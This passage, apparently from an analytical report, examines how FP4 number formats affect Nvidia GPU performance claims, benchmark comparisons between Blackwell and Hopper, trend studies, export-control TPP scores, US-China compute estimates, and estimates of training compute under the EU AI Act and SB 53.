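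*Gradient-Guided Hardware-Native MIXFP4* (2026) reports a smaller gain on a GB200, where FP4 processed prompts 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast as BF16, taking 67% to 88% of the time. *ReQAT* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 3.1 times the BF16 throughput on a B200. Its tests also stored the model's KV cache (its saved intermediate results for earlier tokens) in FP4, which presumably left memory for more simultaneous requests. Converting reasoning models this way without further training badly reduced their accuracy, so Lee and colleagues had to train them further to recover it.

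### FP4 against FP8 in served models

Most commercial users care about how many tokens a GPU can produce for paying customers at an acceptable speed. SemiAnalysis measures this with InferenceX, a continuously updated benchmark. The table compares FP4 with FP8 on B200s as of late 2026, using SemiAnalysis' *B200* results for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (about 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out) and DeepSeek R1 (about 8,000 in and 1,000 out).

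| Model | Tokens per second for each user | FP4 tokens per second per GPU | FP8 tokens per second per GPU | FP4 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 5,971 | 4,431 | 1.35 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 108 | 3,099 | 2,744 | 1.13 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 139 | 1,032 | 912 | 1.13 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73 | 9,789 | 2,754 | 3.6 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | 136 | 2,197 | 1,006 | 2.2 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | 198 | 1,412 | 373 | 3.8 times |

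The Llama results appear to follow Amdahl's law. The DeepSeek results exceed 2, which would be impossible if the format affected only the speed of arithmetic.

One reason is that the table holds the speed for each user fixed. Suppose that in FP8, a GPU needs 8 milliseconds to read the model's weights from memory each time it generates a token for everyone in a batch, plus 0.1 milliseconds for each user. If every user must receive a token every 12 milliseconds, 4 milliseconds remain after the weights are read, enough for 40 users. If FP4 halves both times, reading the weights takes 4 milliseconds and the remaining 8 are enough for 160 users at 0.05 milliseconds each. The GPU then serves four times as many users, although each part of the work is only twice as fast.

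Memory capacity also affects the comparison. GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 744 gigabytes in FP8, too much for the 720 gigabytes on four B200s. In NVFP4 they would need only about 420 gigabytes. In SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* (2026), nearly all the FP4 tests ran on four GPUs, while the FP8 tests used eight. GPUs spend less time exchanging results when a model is split among fewer of them.

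Some of the gain may not come from the format, because SemiAnalysis uses the best available software setup for each side, and these setups can differ. In the last row of the table, the FP4 system was handling about 60 requests at once and the FP8 system about 2, so the 3.8 figure doesn't isolate the effect of using four fewer bits. SemiAnalysis' overview, *NVIDIA B200*, describes FP4 as nearly doubling throughput per chip. That is a reasonable middle value, although none of the six results above is especially close to it.

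### Blackwell against Hopper in use

The first public test of the whole chip came in August 2024, in MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. Nvidia submitted one B200 running Llama 2 70B in FP4. It produced 10,756 tokens per second when requests arrived over time, as they would on a live server, and 11,264 when all were available at the start. Nvidia said these were 4 and 3.7 times the H100's per-GPU results. The ratio of the two chips' peak speeds, each in its fastest format, is about 4.5.

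Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia publishes first Blackwell B200 MLPerf results* raised three objections to comparing the B200's results with the H100's. The B200 ran in FP4 and the H100 in FP8. A single B200 was compared with a machine containing several H100s, and GPUs working together always lose some efficiency. The B200 also had 180 gigabytes of memory, while the H100 had only 80.

The objection about formats is the weakest, because the FP4 model met the benchmark's accuracy requirement without retraining and therefore did the same job. The objection about memory is stronger. The H200 has the same Tensor Core speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and a single H200 generated 4,488 tokens per second with all requests available at the start. The B200 was only 2.5 times as fast as the H200, so a factor of about 1.5 in Nvidia's 3.7-fold figure seems to come from memory and the difference in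 GPU counts.

Later benchmark results addressed the mismatch between the figures. NVIDIA's *Speed Demon* reports that in the April 2025 MLPerf round, eight B200s had three times the throughput of eight H200s on a version of the Llama 2 test with stricter response-time limits.

SemiAnalysis' GLM-5 test of 25 May 2026 is more informative because it includes a B200 running in FP8, which separates the effect of the chip from that of the format. At 80 tokens per second for each user, the B200 in NVFP4 delivered 3.65 times as many tokens per dollar as an H200 in FP8. SemiAnalysis attributes a factor of 1.22 to the new generation and 2.98 to the format. It assumes that a B200 costs $1.95 an hour and an H200 $1.41. Without that price difference, the factor of 1.22 becomes about 1.7 per GPU. This is almost the same as the 1.67-fold increase in memory bandwidth and well below the 2.27-fold increase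 in peak FP8 arithmetic, because memory bandwidth was the main limit on speed in this test.

Multiplying 1.7 by 2.98 gives a total gain of about 5 times per GPU, which happens to match the ratio in the headline comparison. But the hardware contributed less than its peak suggests, and the format contributed more, largely by saving memory.

### What else the 30-times claim contains

At the launch, Nvidia also promised 30 times faster inference, a number often quoted beside the 20 petaflops. It is a projection for a full GB200 rack running a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia's datasheet gives the underlying values as 116 tokens per second per GPU, against 3.5 for the H100. The projection assumes prompts of 32,768 tokens and answers of 1,024, with a wait of at most 5 seconds for the first token and 50 milliseconds for each later token.

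The peak rates differ by a factor of only 5, so most of the claimed 30-fold gain has to come from elsewhere. Nvidia credits both FP4 and NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs. Patel and Nishball analyzed the claim with a simulator, using the H200 as the older chip. Nvidia's chart compares the GB200 in FP4 with the H200 in FP8. With both chips at the same precision, they found a gain of about 18 times.

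Much of the remaining difference comes from the network. A model of this size takes up about 1,830 gigabytes in 8-bit form, far more than a server with eight Hopper GPUs can hold. Nvidia's comparison splits each layer across 64 Hopper GPUs, which exchange partial results several times per layer, at about 50 gigabytes per second between servers. In a GB200 rack, all 72 GPUs communicate at 900 gigabytes per second. Patel and Nishball call the 64-way split the worst possible arrangement for the H200.

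The prompt length also favours Blackwell. Reading 32,768 tokens takes so much arithmetic that an H200 system serving many users at once would miss the 5-second deadline. It therefore has to work in small batches, which keeps its throughput low. With prompts of 512 tokens and answers of 2,000, Patel and Nishball simulated a gain of less than 8 times. However, they did not think Nvidia's scenario was unrealistic, and expected that AI agents might need even longer inputs for each token of output.

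Another projection in Tirumala and Wong's slides is consistent with this explanation. They project a 30-fold gain for the giant model but only a 6-fold gain per GPU for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and fits easily on a few GPUs. When the older chips don't have to spread a model across dozens of GPUs, the projected gain is roughly the ratio of the peak figures.

Nvidia later reported a measured gain of 30 times as well, but for a different quantity. In the April 2025 round of MLPerf, a GB200 rack produced up to 30 times the throughput of an eight-GPU H200 server on Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia says this was because the rack had nine times as many GPUs and was up to 3.4 times faster per GPU.

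## Which figure should studies of computing trends use?

Studies of how fast chips improve should compare dense peaks in one number format at a time, while studies of how much computing AI developers have should use figures for the formats those developers run. The 20-petaflop figure suits neither purpose. Using it instead of the dense FP16 peak raises Nvidia's measured gain between 2016 and 2024 from about 130-fold to more than 1,000-fold.

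### The claim of 1,000 times in eight years

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the larger claim at the Computex trade show in Taipei in June 2024. According to IoT World Today, Huang said that AI computing power had grown 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 teraflops on Nvidia's Pascal GPUs in 2016 to 20,000 on Blackwell. The first number is the FP16 rate of the Pascal P100 and the second is Blackwell's sparse FP4 rate, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

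Blackwell's 20,000 teraflops is 1,053 times the P100's 19, or about ten doublings in eight years. Two of those doublings come from reducing the numbers from 16 bits to 4, and one comes from sparsity. The table compares other Blackwell figures with the same P100 figure.

| Blackwell figure | Petaflops | Gain since 2016 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse | 20 | 1,053 times | 0.8 years |
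| FP4, dense | 10 | 526 times | 0.9 years |
| FP8, dense | 5 | 263 times | 1.0 years |
| FP16, dense | 2.5 | 132 times | 1.1 years |

On the day of the keynote, The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) removed the effect of the shorter format and calculated a gain of 263 times. That figure still includes sparsity, which Nvidia's GPUs did not support until 2020. Without sparsity, the gain is 132 times.

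Huang's choice of chips also made the gain look slightly larger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, lists the P100 at 19 teraflops as an expansion card but 21 as a server module. A GPU in a GB200, the fastest Blackwell version, is 119 times as fast as the server module in dense FP16.

Better circuits explain only part of the remaining gain. The P100 had no Tensor Cores. Its successor, the V100, reached about 31 teraflops in FP16 without them and about 120 with them, so that one design change raised throughput by a factor of about 4. Blackwell also has two dies and costs far more. The Next Platform put the P100's launch price at about $5,000 and expected a Blackwell GPU to cost $35,000 to $40,000. At those prices, a gain of 132 times per GPU is about 18 times per dollar, or a doubling roughly every two years.

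### Why two studies of 16-bit speed disagree

Epoch AI fits a separate trend line for each format and finds that FP16 speed has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that dense FP16 speed has grown by 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Neither result includes FP8 or FP4, so those formats can't explain the difference.

Much of the difference comes from how the studies treat Tensor Cores. Epoch AI mostly plots a chip's Tensor Core rate on a separate trend line from the FP16 rate of its general-purpose circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues use a single line and switch to the Tensor Core rate as soon as a chip has one. In Epoch AI's data, the faster version of the P100, released in April 2016, reached 21 teraflops. The H100, released in September 2022, reached about 130 on its general-purpose circuits and 990 on its Tensor Cores. Between the two chips,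 performance doubled every 2.5 years if the H100's general-purpose rate is used, or every 1.2 years if its Tensor Core rate is used.

Del Sozzo and colleagues justify the single line by arguing that both kinds of circuit share the chip's space, so a designer can trade some of one for more of the other. For AI this seems the better choice, since Tensor Cores do nearly all the multiplication in a modern model. Epoch AI's line is more useful for seeing how chips would have improved without that specialisation, though its data are not entirely consistent. Its FP16 list gives the Tensor Core rate for the B200, 2.2 petaflops, but the rate without Tensor Cores for the H100, 0.13 petaflops.

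The samples differ too. Epoch AI includes gaming cards and chips from AMD, Google, Huawei and others, while Del Sozzo and colleagues use 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Keeping only the best GPU of each year cuts their doubling time to 1.32 years. Counting sparsity for all 102 raises growth to 73% a year, a doubling about every 1.3 years. Huang's two end points give a faster rate than either, even in dense FP16, because the first dates from the year before Tensor Cores arrived. The studies are closer on FP16 speed per dollar, which grew by 41% a year in the Nvidia sample and 30% in Epoch AI's.

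Keeping to one format over such a long period is difficult. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 speeds for the earlier GPUs in their FP16 line. Their FP32 line also changes format, switching in 2020 to TF32, a 19-bit Tensor Core format. Both substitutions are reasonable, but they raise the measured growth.

A study can just as easily use sparse rates by accident. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that Tensor Cores and AI number formats account for about half of the improvement in performance since their introduction. It gives the example of the H100, which it describes as 59 times faster with 8-bit integers (INT8) than in FP32. The rates in its table, 2,000 and 67 trillion operations per second, give a ratio of about 30. The example probably uses the sparse INT8 rate, while the table uses the dense one.

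Del Sozzo and colleagues' stronger objection to Huang's trend, beyond its inconsistency, is that numbers cannot keep getting shorter. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. A forecast that extends the 0.8-year doubling time therefore relies on gains that are running out. This is a good argument against extrapolating the trend, but a weaker one against counting a past gain that developers can use.

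### Total Processing Performance

US export controls have to compare chips that support different formats, and the government's answer is to multiply speed by bit length. The result is Total Processing Performance, or TPP. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

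MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, so 2 × MacTOPS is the dense teraflops figure on a datasheet. One GPU in a GB200 scores 40,000 in FP4 (10,000 × 4), FP8 (5,000 × 8) and FP16 (2,500 × 16). An H100 scores about 15,800 in both FP8 and FP16. The GB200 GPU's score is 2.5 times the H100's, the same as the hardware's gain at equal precision.

Three rules apply in doubtful cases. If the two inputs to a multiplication have different lengths, the longer one counts, so multiplying 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations is an 8-bit operation. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. The score must use the dense rate.

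The main threshold for export licensing is a score of 4,800, which a chip can reach with 300 teraflops at 16 bits or 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed case-by-case review of exports to China for chips that score below 21,000 and meet a limit on memory bandwidth. The H200, which the Bureau names as an example, scores about 15,800 with dense figures, but with sparse figures it would score about 31,700 and exceed the limit.

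### Blackwell Ultra and Rubin

TPP is the same in every format only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. That was true of the first Blackwell GPUs, but not of Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 upgrade that Nvidia sells in a rack called the GB300 NVL72, or Rubin, its 2026 successor. The table lists the peak speeds per GPU from Nvidia's specifications and the TPP calculated from the dense peaks.

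| Peak per GPU, in petaflops | H100 | GB200 | GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, dense | 0.99 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| FP8, dense | 1.98 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| FP4, dense | no FP4 support | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| FP4, sparse | no FP4 support | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 140,000 |

Nvidia lists the GB300 rack at 1,440 petaflops of sparse FP4 and 1,080 of dense, or 20 and 15 for each of its 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Blackwell Ultra is 50% faster than its predecessor in dense FP4 but no faster in FP8, FP16 or sparse FP4, the headline figure. Its TPP rises to 60,000 because TPP takes the highest score at any precision, although in FP8 it would still be 40,000. A trend line for INT8 would show a fall from 5,000 trillion operations per second for a GPU in a GB200 to 160 trillion for Blackwell Ultra, based on Epoch AI's figures.

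Two FP4 figures circulate for Rubin, which has caused some confusion. Tom's Hardware reported 50 petaflops for inference, 5 times a GB200's rate, and 35 for training, 3.5 times Blackwell's. Nvidia labels the 50 as sparse and the 35 as dense in the footnotes to its specifications. Both multiples use Blackwell's dense rate of 10 petaflops as the baseline, so the fivefold gain comes from comparing a sparse figure with a dense one. The gain is 2.5 times when both figures are sparse.

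The 3.5-times figure is safer because it doesn't depend on how many zeros a model's activations contain. There is also a case for 5 times, since Rubin can apply its sparsity without retraining the model and hardly anyone used Blackwell's sparsity.

The bigger problem for trend studies is relying on FP16 alone. Del Sozzo and colleagues left FP8 and FP4 out of their trends because halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so readers could work out the speeds of the shorter formats from FP16. They noted Blackwell Ultra as an exception, and Rubin is a larger one. Rubin's dense FP16 peak is only 1.6 times the GB200's, while its FP8 and FP4 peaks are 3.5 times as high. Spread over two years, these gains mean that speed doubles about every three years in FP16 and every 1.1 years in FP8 and FP4. A study needs separate lines for FP8 and FP4 because FP16 alone would now miss most of the improvement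 that AI developers can use.

### The US lead over China in computing power

The choice of format can more than double a policy estimate. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), compares the AI computing power that the United States and China would gain from chips made in 2026. If China receives no American chips, legally or by smuggling, it puts the US advantage at 21 times with Blackwell GPUs counted in FP8 and 49 times with them counted in FP4. An earlier IFP estimate using TPP came to 31 times.

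IFP treats a Blackwell Ultra GPU as three times as powerful in FP4 as in FP8. But the top of the range is only 2.3 times the bottom, presumably because the US total also includes other chips, such as Google's and Amazon's, which IFP describes as unable to train in 4 bits.

The same choice affects how attractive older chips look to a Chinese buyer. In IFP's figures for eight-GPU servers, the H200 provides 81% as much peak arithmetic per dollar of rent as Blackwell Ultra when both run in FP8, but only 27% as much if Blackwell Ultra runs in FP4. After adding networking and energy costs, IFP puts the FP8 figure at about 70% and concludes that Chinese companies could match an American training cluster for roughly 50% more money. That conclusion holds only if American companies train in FP8.

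In December 2025, IFP had two good reasons to prefer FP8. It knew of no leading model that had used Blackwell's extra FP4 speed in training, and Hopper GPUs can also save memory by storing weights in 4 bits. The first reason is weaker now that Nvidia has trained a 550-billion-parameter model with real FP4 multiplications. But earlier formats took three to four years to spread widely, according to Epoch AI data that IFP reproduces. If FP4 follows the same path, the lower end of the range is the better guide to training in 2026, and the upper end will become more relevant later.

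Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate of the effect of export controls also depends on FP4, even though their trend lines exclude it. They calculate that the best Nvidia GPU available in the United States has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200 and 23.6 times that of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China. That GPU is the B300, the Blackwell Ultra version for ordinary servers, with 14 petaflops in dense FP4 and 4.5 in FP8. Its TPP is 56,000 in FP4, which produces the published ratios, but 36,000 in FP8. For a buyer who runs everything in FP8, the ratios are about 2.3 and 15.

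### Estimating the computing used in training

Researchers often estimate the computing used to train a model by multiplying the number of GPUs, the training time, the peak rate per GPU and the utilisation (the share of that peak the GPUs achieved). Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 GPUs in GB200 systems for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. The table gives the total computing for each possible peak rate.

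| Rate used in the estimate | Petaflops per GPU | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 2.5 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| FP8, dense | 5 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| FP4, dense | 10 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| FP4, sparse | 20 | 6.2 × 10^26 |

If the developer trained in BF16, the first row is right and the headline rate overstates the total by a factor of eight. Many runs mix formats and need a rate in between. For example, a run might use FP4 for the forward pass and FP8 for the backward pass, which takes twice as many operations. At peak, a GPU needs 1 second for 10 million billion forward operations and 4 seconds for the 20 million billion backward ones. That is 30 million billion operations in 5 seconds, or 6 petaflops, which gives a total of 1.9 × 10^26 operations for the run.

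Calculating the number of operations from the size of the model and its training data avoids the problem. For each token, a typical weight takes part in one multiply-and-add step in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each step counts as two operations, so the total is six per weight per token. Nvidia's experiment with 12 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, whether run in NVFP4 or FP8. Companies often keep the sizes of their models and training data secret, so outsiders estimate the total from the hardware instead.

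The difference can decide whether a law appears to apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. All four totals in the table exceed the European threshold, and all but the BF16 total exceed the Californian one. An outsider who used the headline rate for a BF16 run would wrongly conclude that SB 53 covered the model.

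Neither law specifies a bit length, so an FP4 multiplication counts as much as an FP16 one. Switching to FP8 at the same utilisation would double the number of operations the GPUs perform in the same 90 days, taking the example run over 10^26. The multiplications that sparsity skips would not add to the total, because the GPUs never perform them.

Export controls treat bit length in the opposite way, giving a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one. This weighting makes sense for rating a chip, because the shorter operation takes less hardware, but it would work badly as a legal measure of training. A developer who moved from BF16 to FP4 could cut the official total by up to three-quarters and still get nearly the same model.
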